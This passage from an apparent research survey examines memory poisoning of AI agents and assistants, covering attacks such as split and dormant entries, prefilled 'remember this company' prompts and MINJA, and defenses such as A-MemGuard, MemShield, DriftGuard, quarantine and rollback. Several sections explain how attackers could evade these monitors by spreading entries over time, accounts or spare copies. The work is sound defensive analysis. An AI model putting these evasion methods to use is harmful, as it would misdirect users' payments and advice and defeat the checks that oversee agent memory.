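Under the least-trusted-source rule, a thousand untrusted notes have no more authority than one, because the rule uses the lowest trust level among the sources instead of an average or a vote. Louck tested delays of up to eight sessions between planting a note and using it. The attack succeeded 51% to 61% of the time without a defense and never with origin-based authority.

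A patient attacker therefore has to get the false information upgraded. Careless merging can do this, as can a threshold that ignores weak links. Corroboration is harder to exploit, but an attacker could send the same false bank details to a company's purchasing department in March and its accounting department in May, and each might enter them into its own database. The runtime may then find the same details in two trusted sources and treat them as corroborated, unless it can trace both entries to the same sender. Louck's definition of independence excludes sources with a shared origin, but enforcing it requires records of how people filled those databases.

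The user's approval is probably the attacker's easiest route. An attacker who can keep planting items for different suppliers may need only one mistaken approval. If a user approves one bad prompt in ten and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval after n prompts is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 50% at seven prompts and 90% at 22.

The damage from a mistaken approval depends on what the approval covers. In Motwani's version, the false account is recorded as a permanent statement by the user, and later payments go to that account without a prompt. Louck, like Maloyan and Namiot, instead ties each approval to one exact action and lets the runtime use it only once. A mistake then misdirects only one payment, but a genuine monthly invoice may need twelve approvals a year instead of one, and frequent prompts may make users less careful.

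### Drafts and advice

These gates control only payments and other actions with outside effects, so an untrusted memory can still shape what the user reads. Some requests in Motwani's experiment asked the agent only to prepare something, such as a line in a draft payment sheet. When only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet used an untrusted memory in 74 of 156 drafts, but never for a real action. Luna used one for 77 of 109 drafts, Terra for 107 of 114, Llama for all 171, Haiku for 8 of 91, and Gemini for none.

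Drafts triggered no confirmation prompt, and the attack success rates exclude them. If the user copies a false account from the draft into a bank's website, the payment goes to the attacker without passing through the runtime. If the user instead tells the agent to pay everything on the sheet, the gate can work only if the runtime has kept a source label for each line. Otherwise the false account appears to come from the user's own document.

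Advice is even harder to control this way, because it may contain no account number or address to check. Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defense tested, including origin-based authority, which is designed to block actions rather than opinions. The runtime can show the sources behind an answer, but the user still has to judge them. An attacker who spends a year planting mild praise for one supplier doesn't need the agent to pay anyone, because the user may follow the agent's recommendation and place the order.

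## Human review of what consumer assistants remember

An assistant that only gives advice never triggers a payment gate, so the user has to notice when a planted memory has biased it. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot all let users read and correct what the assistant remembers. Most of this review happens after the assistant has saved the memory, and only if the user thinks to look.

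### Which saves people hear about

Assistants used to save mainly when someone asked. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a newer system that builds a memory from many conversations in the background, without explicit requests. Claude saves while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved, which the next conversation takes into account.

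*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) explains that Gemini also draws on connected apps. Users can choose which Google apps to connect, but a user who connects Gmail hasn't approved each fact that Gemini may take from their emails, which can come from anyone.

| Assistant | What it learns without a request | Notice when it saves | What the user agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
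| ChatGPT | Details from chats and, on some plans, files and connected apps | None described in OpenAI's help page | Memory as a whole, through on/off settings |
| Gemini | Details from chats and connected apps | None described in Google's help pages | Each connected app; memory itself is on by default in the UK |
| Claude | Everyday topics | For sensitive topics only | Sensitive topics as a group; memory itself is on by default for individuals |
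| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Personalization from chat history | "Memory updated", after a save the user requested | Memory as a whole, through settings |

The UK default comes from Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and Microsoft (2025) told administrators about Copilot's use of chat history. When a user asks Copilot to save something, Microsoft says a notice appears after the information is stored. Microsoft calls this notice "subtle" in a separate post. An app may also show a notice that its help page doesn't mention.

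Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the strictest rule. Claude saves sensitive topics, such as health or religion, only if the user has opted in, and it shows a notice each time it does. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics on those versions.

Making the save depend on the notice is a good design, but Anthropic uses it to protect privacy, so a notice is triggered only by sensitive topics and not by a planted claim that some firm is the best cloud provider. Another privacy rule may also block some planted entries. Claude never saves financial account numbers, even on request, which should keep a thief's bank account number out of this memory.

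### What people can look up afterward

Google's Memory summary, which began rolling out in November 2026, sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as relationships, work and preferences. Users can edit or delete details and check a history of changes, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026). Google officially offers it to paying adults in the US, though Keverenge also found it on a free account outside the US. Claude lists its memories as short files, one per topic. ChatGPT has a memory summary and can also show sources below an answer, such as the past chat or email it used.

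None of this guarantees that users see everything an assistant has remembered or used. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not include everything that shaped an answer. Gemini can put a "Your saved info" label under an answer, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label is sometimes wrong. Asking the assistant directly isn't reliable either, since Ellis found that Gemini's answers about its own memory were inconsistent and didn't always reveal how much it had stored.

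Deleting something can also take more steps than people expect. If a user deletes a chat, Claude keeps the memories it made from it. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring up a detail less often but leaves the original source in place. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini learned from a connected app to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app.

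### Buttons that plant a recommendation

Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary businesses were already trying to influence what assistants remember. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies was a security vendor. Free software for adding such buttons helps explain how the practice spread.

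These figures count attempts. A single prompt may have reached one inbox or many, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. The results varied between assistants and over time. A count based on email would also miss any button whose link nobody emailed, so more than 31 companies may be doing this. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and reports that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported.

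The source labels described for the office assistant might not have helped here. The planted instruction appears in the box where the user normally types, so it looks like the user's own request unless the software records that a link filled the box. Microsoft also warns that people can be tricked into pasting prompts that contain memory commands. In both cases, people trigger a save they don't understand, and asking for their consent doesn't help much if they think they are agreeing to a summary.

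Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant remembers and to delete entries they don't remember creating. In its demonstration, the planted entry appeared in the list, so a user who looked could have removed it. But this is a poor test when the assistant creates most entries by itself, because users won't remember creating most of the genuine ones either.

The wording of a memory entry may not help the user recognize its source either. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans about owning two cats, and the memory summary listed this in English. The rewording was harmless in this case, but if an entry came from a web page, a user who sees it reworded is less likely to recall that page.

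Sometimes a saved memory comes from text the user never saw. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that memory poisoning has been demonstrated on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint, in which text hidden from human readers describes a company as the official provider for emergency travel bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact about the user's organization and recommends the company a month later, after a canceled flight. Someone who reviewed the entry before then might reasonably mistake it for their employer's policy.

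### How long people keep paying attention

Asking for approval before every save would show people each entry, but they might not read it. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser security warnings, cited in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, found that the share of people who click through a warning varies widely and can be high. The variation is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that people heed some warnings. However, browser warnings are only a rough guide to memory prompts, since most memories concern nothing dangerous.

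Repetition probably makes things worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in 2026 that repeated approval requests from AI agents wear down the scrutiny they depend on. (Motwani's simulated user, who approved one bad prompt in ten, was an assumption and not a measurement of real people.)

Users would pay less attention to reviewing memories over time because they would rarely find a planted one. Suppose an assistant proposes five memories a day, or 1,825 a year, and one in a thousand is planted. Carefully reviewing each for ten seconds would take about five hours a year and catch about two planted entries. A user who approved everything without reading would be right 99.9% of the time and rarely find out about the exceptions, so daily use would give them almost no reason to be careful.

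Asking users about fewer saves can therefore catch more planted entries. Suppose the assistant asks about every save, and users get so tired of the prompts that they catch only 20% of planted entries. If it asked only about the riskiest saves, which included 40% of planted entries, and users caught 70% of those, they would catch 28% overall. These percentages are invented, and asking less often could catch fewer entries if attackers switched to subjects that don't trigger prompts.

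Under Forcepoint's proposal, as TechRadar describes it, software would give each memory a risk score. The score would be higher if the text is written to influence future behavior or names a company the user has never dealt with. Payment details and security contacts would get extra weight regardless of their source. If a new memory contradicted an existing one, the software would hold it until the user confirmed it. The user would therefore be asked about a change of travel provider, but not about a first recommendation on a subject with no stored memories, unless its risk score was high enough to flag it.

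People could also share the work of review. *Ask, Forget, Repair* describes a system called PerMIT, in which one user's endorsement can spare others the same question. Its developers measured how many approvals this saved in a simulated community. Sharing should reduce fatigue, but a careless endorsement, or one from an attacker's account, could affect many people.

### Users and trained staff

The user and a trained reviewer know different things. Only the user can say whether they have 20 playlists or prefer aisle seats. But users see only their own assistant's memories, so they can't tell that thousands of other users' assistants stored the same praise for the same company in the same week. The assistant provider's security staff could see this pattern, and they know what planted text tends to look like.

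Privacy rules limit what staff can inspect. On Claude's plans for organizations, owners can't view or edit a member's individual memories in the settings, and Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to them. Administrators can export memories along with conversation histories, so they could investigate a problem, but exporting would be a clumsy way to make routine checks.

Microsoft suggests that staff look at the links instead. It published searches that security teams can run on email, Teams messages and click records to find links to AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that somebody received or clicked such a link, but doesn't show whether the assistant saved anything. Staff could then ask those people to check what their assistants have saved, which is much more reasonable than asking everyone to check every month. The searches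 would miss a prompt that states a recommendation without any of the listed words.

### Auditing a sample of training data

Trained staff are the only realistic reviewers for data on its way into a model's weights, because no single user sees the dataset. They can't read all of it, so they might audit a random sample. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 items and 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. A random item is clean with probability 0.99975, so the chance that an audit of 1,000 items includes at least one poisoned item is

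1 − 0.99975^1,000 ≈ 22%.

The reviewer still has to recognize a poisoned item when they read it. If they recognize half of the poisoned items they read, the chance that the audit finds any of them falls to about 12%.

| Items audited | Hours, at one minute each | Chance of including any poison | Chance of finding any, if reviewers recognize 50% | Chance of finding any, if reviewers recognize 10% |
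|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 22% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 1,667 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

Auditing 100,000 items would take one person most of a year, and it makes sense only for data that a developer will use for a long time. With a new model every five hours, even the 1,000-item audit would need several people working in parallel around the clock.

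As with automatic filters, most flagged items would be clean. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of clean items, a sample of 1,000 produces about ten false alarms but contains, on average, only 0.25 poisoned items.

Removing one of 250 poisoned items leaves 249 in place, so a random audit is useful mainly if finding one item helps the reviewer find the rest, for example because the same accounts submitted them. If each item came from a different account and reads like an ordinary opinion, the reviewer may have no way to find the others.

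### Reviewing groups instead of items

A person who reviews entries one at a time can't see patterns across them, however well they understand the text. Software that checks each entry separately has the same limitation. Some attackers also avoid leaving anything suspicious in the entry itself. TechRadar describes a published attack called MINJA, which shortens its text step by step until the suspicious wording is gone and only the false record remains.

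Grouping the items could make the pattern visible. Suppose six entries in someone's memory favor the same travel company, and each looks like a minor preference. If the assistant listed them together and showed that all six came from web pages opened in August, not from anything the user typed, the user might well become suspicious. Such a list would require the subject, source and date of each entry.

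Current products offer some of the features needed to review memories in groups. Gemini and Claude sort memories by topic, Gemini also keeps a history of changes, and ChatGPT offers version history on some plans. However, a grouped view could mislead users. If a model condenses six planted entries into "prefers this company for travel", it removes the repetition that would have revealed the attack.

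Staff could group training data in the same way. Suppose the 1,000,000 items are ratings on 20,000 subjects, and an obscure database library normally gets 25 ratings a month. If an attacker adds 250 in one month, the library's total rises to 275, or 11 times the usual number. A reviewer who looked at the 100 subjects with the largest relative increases would probably notice it. At a minute per subject, this review would take less than two hours, while a random audit would take 17 hours and have a 22% chance of including any of the attacker's ratings.

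An attacker who spreads the 250 ratings over a year adds about 21 a month, so the monthly count rises only from 25 to 46. Ratings for many small subjects could nearly double in a month for innocent reasons, such as a new release or a popular video. Comparing the whole year with the previous one would reveal the full increase, but like any fixed baseline, it would also flag subjects that had become popular without manipulation.

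The case for grouped review rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments. TechRadar's account of Forcepoint's proposal includes no test results. OpenAI evaluated its new memory system on whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current, but these tests don't measure whether people can spot a planted entry. A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to plant a few related entries in the assistant memories of consenting volunteers, then compare how many they find in a plain list and in views grouped by topic, source and date.

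## Poison split across many memory entries

An attacker can plant several entries in an agent's memory that each supply a different piece of the attack, so that someone who reads any one of them finds nothing wrong. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases to compare such split attacks with simpler ones.

### Single, split and dormant attacks

The benchmark has three levels. At level one, a single record does all the harm. For example, a message tells the agent that the company's software service has moved, and gives an address that belongs to the attacker.

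At level two, the attacker splits the false information across several records. In one conversation they mention the company has two environments for running its software. In a second they say the newer one responds faster, and in a third they give its address, which is again the attacker's. If a user later asks the agent to release a program to the faster environment, the agent may combine the three records and send the program to the attacker.

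At level three, a record has no effect until a certain situation arises. For example, a note that tells the agent to send a blind copy of every month-end financial report to an audit address changes nothing until somebody asks for one of those reports.

The pieces of a split attack aren't always individually harmless. The note with the attacker's address could fail a check for unfamiliar addresses, whatever the other notes contain.

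Gao and colleagues ran each case with and without the poison on ten models. The newest were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced. They tested three memory designs, which store whole passages of text, separate extracted facts, or notes summarized in layers. Without poison, the models gave the right answer 94.40% of the time. With poison and no defense, 62.55% of answers matched what the attacker wanted. GPT-5 was the most vulnerable model at 66.87% and the older GPT-4o was the least at 54.67%, so newer models were not necessarily safer. The design that stores whole passages was the easiest to poison, and the one that stores extracted facts was the hardest. Poison from tools or other agents worked more often than poison in a user's message.

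### What the filters missed

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's aim under each defense.

| Defense | Single record | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 |
| Safety and consistency check before storage | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 |
| Memory sanitization | 8.36 | 29.80 | 36.99 |
| SmoothLLM, which tests altered copies of the text | 9.24 | 31.35 | 37.55 |
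| Erase-and-check, which tests the text with parts deleted | 10.78 | 30.49 | 36.12 |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 |
| PromptGuard, a trained injection detector | 12.57 | 30.38 | 35.11 |
| Input moderation | 14.74 | 31.63 | 39.63 |
| Filter for improbable text, adapted to the benchmark | 20.72 | 28.12 | 36.97 |
| The same filter in its standard form | 50.49 | 45.18 | 68.75 |
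| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.70 | 17.04 | 71.79 |
| Filter for unusually novel memories | 41.07 | 20.41 | 54.07 |
| Several defenses combined | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 |

The consistency check removed 89% of successful single-record attacks but only 56% of successful split attacks. The other content filters also removed a smaller share of split attacks, 39% to 57% compared with 54% to 82% of single-record attacks. These ranges exclude the standard improbable-text filter, which hardly worked and cut accuracy to 61.28% even when there was no poison.

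Dormant attacks, which Gao and colleagues rank as the hardest, succeeded most often under nearly every filter, but they also succeeded most often with no defense. Each of these filters removed a larger share of the dormant attacks than of the split ones. A dormant note still contains its whole instruction for a filter to find, whereas splitting the message removes much of the evidence from each record.

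Two defenses that did little against single records worked well against split attacks. One of them, ranking by source reliability, cut the split attacks' success rate from 51.73% to 17.04%. This is probably because a split attack fails if any piece is missing when the agent answers. Suppose an attack has three pieces and retrieval has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, it finds all three 51% of the time. A ranking that lowers the chance for each piece to 60% reduces this to 22%.

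An attacker who knows about the ranking can plant a spare copy of each piece. If each copy is retrieved 60% of the time, the agent finds at least one of the two copies 84% of the time and gets all three pieces 59% of the time. This assumes that retrieval has room for the copies, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. In their tests of the write-time defenses, 38.59% of split attacks got every piece into memory, but the agent never retrieved them all together. In attacks where it did, the pieces caused the harmful answer 83.6% of the time.

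### Comparing the conclusions that memories lead to

Since each record may look fine alone, a gate can instead compare the memories that the software retrieves for the same request. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conclusions that these memories lead to. For example, an agent that chooses which email to handle first might have stored the advice to always prefer urgent-looking ones. This is reasonable for genuine emails, but it would also put an urgent-looking phishing email first.

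A-MemGuard retrieves four related memories and has the model reason about the request from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and the relations between them, then measures how far each chain departs from the others. If three chains lead to an ordinary email and the fourth leads to the phishing email, A-MemGuard discards the memory behind the fourth and stores that faulty chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares its plan with the stored lessons and makes it reconsider if any are similar.

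Wei and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions about health records. Without a defense, poison reached the agent in every attack, and all the attacks succeeded. With A-MemGuard, poison got through retrieval in about 2% of attacks or fewer. The end-to-end success rate fell less, to 36.17% in two of four setups and to 12.77% and 6.38% in the others. The paper's headline reduction of more than 95% fits the retrieval figures much better than the end-to-end ones.

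The method also depends on having enough unpoisoned memories to compare. In one setup, attacks succeeded 42.13% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4.25% when it retrieved eight. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious.

That assumption fails if an attacker plants more copies. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested A-MemGuard with several paraphrases of the same poison. The attack succeeded 36.0% of the time with three copies and 68.1% with five. The agent retrieved only four memories per request, so five copies could fill every place. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard also failed against an attack that floods the store with forged records of past reasoning, although the defense worked when there were few forgeries.

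An attacker needs fewer planted entries to form a majority when the topic is rare. If an agent has two genuine notes about a supplier, three planted ones are a majority. If it has no genuine notes, there is nothing to compare the planted ones with. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard to another kind of agent, skips the comparison when there is only one record, because a consensus of one is undefined. Even on a common topic, the attacker needs a majority only among the retrieved memories, not in the whole store. In Karunanidhi's test of Aegis, all three false exchanges were retrieved every time, and with only four places for retrieved memories, they might have been enough for a majority. These points about rare and common topics follow from how A-MemGuard works, but the tests with extra copies did not measure them separately.

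A-MemGuard's comparison ignores when each memory was written, so waiting between writes wouldn't weaken the attack. Splitting the message should also help the attacker. A-MemGuard has the model reason from one memory at a time, so if the harm comes only from combining three notes, it won't appear in any single chain of reasoning. The check against past lessons might still catch the final plan, but only if A-MemGuard had caught a similar one before. Gao and colleagues did not include A-MemGuard in their comparison of defenses, so this is also an inference.

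A-MemGuard also discards a lot of harmless information. *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's published code on medical records with four memories per question. A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned memories retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones. When Li and colleagues tested recall of long conversations without any attack, A-MemGuard lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1% on one model and from 50.4% to 19.7% on another.

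These losses make sense if useful memories often contribute different things. One note about a patient may concern an allergy and another a dosage, and both can be correct even though they lead to different conclusions. *SMSR* tested a simpler defense related to A-MemGuard. This defense compares the model's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. Only 3.8% of attacks with a single planted entry succeeded. The questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model couldn't know, so the two answers always differed when the memory was poisoned. An answer based on a true note about those policies would presumably have differed from the model's guess as well.

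Li and colleagues designed SAFE-Mem to limit how each claim can be used based on the channel it came through, so repeating a claim gives it no extra authority. The design doesn't use voting. Its attack success rate stayed between 5.6% and 7.5% when extra copies were added. But Li and colleagues exclude attacks that rely only on a false fact and don't falsely claim the user's authority. For those attacks, they recommend adding a defense that checks content.

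### Looking for coordination in the metadata

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, start from the records about the memories instead of their text. Their tool takes the four memories retrieved for a question and calculates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the share of pairs written within a short time of each other
- writer overlap, which is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of memories
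- the largest share of memories with the same context tag, such as the session they came from.

In one example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. Three of the four retrieved entries say yes, and one writer added all three within four seconds in a single session. The fourth is a genuine definition from another writer. Three of the six possible pairs of entries are close in time, so the timing score is 0.5. The four entries have two writers, so the writer overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the four entries share a session, so the session score is 0.75. A formula trained on earlier examples combines these into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield raises an alarm without using a language model.

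If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each entry's text and estimates the probability that it is malicious. MemShield takes the highest of the four estimates and compares it with a threshold set on clean examples. With N clean examples and a target rate α, the probability of a false alarm from this judge is at most

α + 1/(N + 1).

For α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is about 8.2%. It holds for any language model, however bad its judgments, but only if future clean data resembles the calibration examples.

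The researchers tested 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods and datasets. The judge alone detected an average of 38% of attacks, and none with one model, which gave nearly every entry a probability close to 1. MemShield as a whole detected 99% while using about a third as many judgments. Its false-alarm rate was 9.6%, somewhat above the 8.2% bound, and it exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. This is probably partly because the guarantee covers only the judge, and the metadata check adds false alarms of its own. The check's threshold is set so that about 5% of clean batches would exceed it.

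Deshmukh and colleagues also tested attackers who know which metadata the tool uses. Changing writers lowered detection to 73%, and spreading the entries over time lowered it to 87%. Evading all three measures lowered it to 47%, not far above the judge's average when used alone.

Suppose an attacker plants three entries a month apart, each from a different account and in a different session. The three numbers are then 0, 0 and 0.25, exactly what four unrelated honest entries would produce. The time window in the tests was at most six hours, so one entry a day would already be slow enough. An operator could widen the window to several months, but most honest entries would then count as a burst.

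MemShield may also mistake honest entries for a coordinated attack, though the tests don't isolate this problem. For example, someone planning a trip with a personal assistant may create a dozen notes in one evening, all with the same writer, session and date. MemShield therefore seems better suited to a store with many writers. If the operator regularly recalibrates the thresholds on recent data, an attacker might also raise them gradually, as in the boiling-frog attacks on network monitors.

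### Measuring what a memory makes the agent do

An attacker can choose when to write and which accounts to use, but the poison still has to change the agent's behavior eventually. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect that change. In its example, an agent retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One looks odd but is harmless, while another reads like routine guidance but directs the payment to an attacker. Changing the routine-looking memory keeps the user's credentials from leaking, but changing any of the other four does not.

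DriftGuard learns from replays of past tasks. At each step, it runs the rest of the task with the original memories, then again with one memory rewritten to remove any suspicious instruction. It records whether the next action changed, whether an attack stopped, whether a rule violation stopped, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded. It does this three times for each memory and takes the majority result.

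Replaying every task this way in live use would take about 20 times as long as DriftGuard does. Pan and colleagues instead train a model with 7 billion weights to predict the four results before the agent acts. If any predicted probability reaches a threshold, another language model rewrites the memory, removing the suspected instruction and keeping the useful facts.

On one benchmark, three kinds of attack succeeded 47% to 77% of the time without a defense, 10% to 14% with A-MemGuard and 3% to 5% with DriftGuard. The agent also completed more of its real tasks. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 for A-MemGuard.

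Harmful memories were harder to pick out on MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark of memory attacks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. When DriftGuard flagged 10% of the harmless memories, it caught 55% of the harmful ones, so only about one flagged memory in five was harmful. DriftGuard rewrites memories instead of deleting them, so a false alarm may do little damage, but far fewer tasks succeeded when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that it rewrote nearly every memory.

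DriftGuard scores a memory when the agent is about to use it, so an attacker gains nothing just by planting the memory a year earlier or from another account. An attacker who knows how the training works has a better option, because the replays change only one memory at a time. Gao and colleagues, who removed memories in their own tests to trace the cause of harmful answers, used a measure that makes this weakness easy to see. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of removing either of two memories, and Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both, their interaction is

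Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

Let 1 mean that the attack stops and 0 that nothing changes. If the attack needs both memories, removing either one stops it, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Replays that change one memory at a time would correctly identify both as harmful. If the two memories are copies and either is enough for the attack, removing one does nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The same replays would wrongly label both harmless.

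In Gao and colleagues' split attacks, the average interaction was positive (0.176 on their scale), which suggests that the pieces mostly depended on one another. DriftGuard might therefore do reasonably well on that benchmark. It would do poorly if the attacker added a spare copy of every piece, because removing one copy would leave the other in place. It could also do poorly against ten mildly favorable notes about a supplier, if removing any one of them leaves the recommendation unchanged.

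Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't capture interactions among memories, but they didn't test either of these attacks. The trained model might still flag the copies because they resemble training notes that were harmful on their own. Pan and colleagues also warn that rewriting a flagged memory may not make it safe against new kinds of attack.

### Waiting for independent support

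An agent can also save what it reads without yet treating it as true. *Before It Persists* describes SAGE-Mem, a quarantine for agents that handle both text and images. It stores observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough independent support and nothing conflicts with them. Unlike a fixed delay, this quarantine has no time limit, so an unsupported claim can stay in it forever.

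On long conversations with planted falsehoods, a strict setting kept all the observed poison out of the agent's beliefs, but the agent completed only 46.0% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 64.2% for a defense that worked at retrieval. The loss in task success was much smaller in a web browsing test. A version of SAGE-Mem made for browsing blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite a correct answer, and task success was 15.5%, compared with 16.0% without an attack. In a broader test that also included text in images and false captions, the share of attacks that got poison written to memory fell from 25.52% to 3.69%. Poison still reached retrieval in 36.94% of attacks, down from 56.36%.

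This quarantine most delays true facts that few people mention. Suppose the agent needs two independent sources before it believes a claim, and each month there is a 20% chance that an honest source mentions an obscure supplier's new address. After the first mention, the second takes five months on average. An attacker can supply two false mentions in a day, or wait a month between them to look less suspicious. The agent could therefore believe the false address long before the true one.

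A stricter independence test would make the attack harder, but it would have to detect the kind of false corroboration Louck describes. The agent can also corroborate a planted entry itself. Yang and colleagues distinguish poison that persists in its original entry from poison that propagates, for example when an agent acts on a planted instruction and then saves a note about what it did. If the quarantine counts that note as another source, the planted entry can appear to have independent support. SAGE-Mem's rule would have to trace both entries to the same origin to prevent this.

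Split attacks can get through more easily because some of their statements may be true and well supported. If a company does have two environments and the newer one is faster, for example, the attacker has to manufacture support only for the false address. The rule against conflicts may also help an attacker who only wants to cause disruption, since one false observation could keep a true one from becoming a belief. These weaknesses are all inferences from the rule, because the published results cover direct and paraphrased overwriting and attacks through images, but not a slow attacker who builds up false support from several accounts.

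### When the log doesn't show what the agent remembered

Every gate that compares retrieved memories needs a record of which ones the agent received. Some agents fetch memories with a tool call, which appears in the log. For others, the surrounding software finds relevant memories and adds them to the model's input automatically. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) measures how this difference affects a monitor that reads only the agent's tool calls.

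The attacks tried to make the agent email information to an outsider. When the agent had to fetch the attacker's address through a logged call, the log showed a retrieval before the email in all 289 successful attacks in the main tests. In one version of the experiment with GPT-4.1, this pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks with logged retrieval and in none of the 141 with automatic retrieval. The second result is true almost by definition, as Leong acknowledges, because automatic retrieval involves no call that the monitor could have recorded. Another kind of monitor might still catch those attacks, for instance by flagging an unfamiliar recipient when the agent sends the email.

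Even with a complete log of tool calls, flagging sessions in which an agent retrieves information and then sends an email produces many false alarms. Across 13 models, this pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions are attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. Checking for recipients outside the company flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails in a test, and requiring both signs still flagged 45% of them. Leong had recommended the retrieval pattern as a first filter but withdrew that advice after these results.

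Operators can make automatic retrieval visible by having the software log it as a separate event, which standard monitoring tools already support, but this doesn't remove the false alarms. For a split attack, the log would also have to list every memory entry in the model's input, because a record of only the entry with the attacker's address wouldn't show which other entries led the agent to use that address.

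## Removing poison from memory after it is found

An operator who finds a poisoned memory can remove the poison in two main ways. One is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the memory saved before the poison arrived, for which the operator only needs to know when it arrived. The other is derivation-based deletion, which removes the bad entry and every summary or merged note the software made from it. This requires a record of which entries were used to make each summary or note.

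*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a snapshot system that copies the agent's entire memory at every write and stores a short description of each change. A user can pick a version by number or describe in ordinary words what to undo, in which case the software searches the descriptions for the best match. After a version is restored, the agent can read only what its memory held when that version was saved.

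### A false bank account found on day 60

Suppose an agent saves ten genuine notes a day, and its software takes a snapshot every night. On day 0, the agent reads an email with a false bank account for a supplier and saves the account in a note. On day 5, the software summarizes this note together with four genuine ones about the same supplier. On day 20, it merges the summary into a payment guide that also covers other suppliers. The software keeps all the original notes. On day 60, the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, and the owner finds the false account in the guide.

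| Method | Removes the false account from | Leaves it in | Genuine memory lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the note from day 0 | The note | The summary and the guide | None |
| Restore the snapshot from the night before day 0 | Everything | Nothing | About 600 notes |
| Delete the note and everything derived from it | Everything, if the records are complete | Nothing, if the records are complete | The summary and the guide, until the software rebuilds them |
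| Restore the oldest snapshot, if the operator keeps them for only 30 days | Nothing | The note, the summary and the guide | About 300 notes |

Restoring the old snapshot removes the poison completely but also erases two months of legitimate work. Reviewing the 600 lost notes and adding the good ones back would take at least ten hours at a minute per note. Derivation-based deletion takes much less work here because the software can rebuild the guide from the original notes. If the software had discarded those notes after merging them, deleting the guide would also have removed its genuine details about other suppliers.

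If the operator keeps snapshots for only 30 days, the oldest one dates from ten days after the merge, so restoring it loses 300 notes and removes no poison. Derivation-based deletion still works, provided the derivation records have not expired with the snapshots. Keeping those records longer should take little storage, since they only need to identify entries, not copy them.

### Copies that a deletion misses

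Deleting only the original entry often fails to remove the poison. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites SkillJack, an attack on agents that turn past experience into reusable procedures called skills. Of the attacks that worked through such a skill, 80.0% persisted after the original poisoned records were deleted.

Telling the agent that a memory is wrong may not help either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested written corrections that left the malicious memory in the store, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The test used the type of malicious memory that had worked best, so a plain false fact might be easier to correct.

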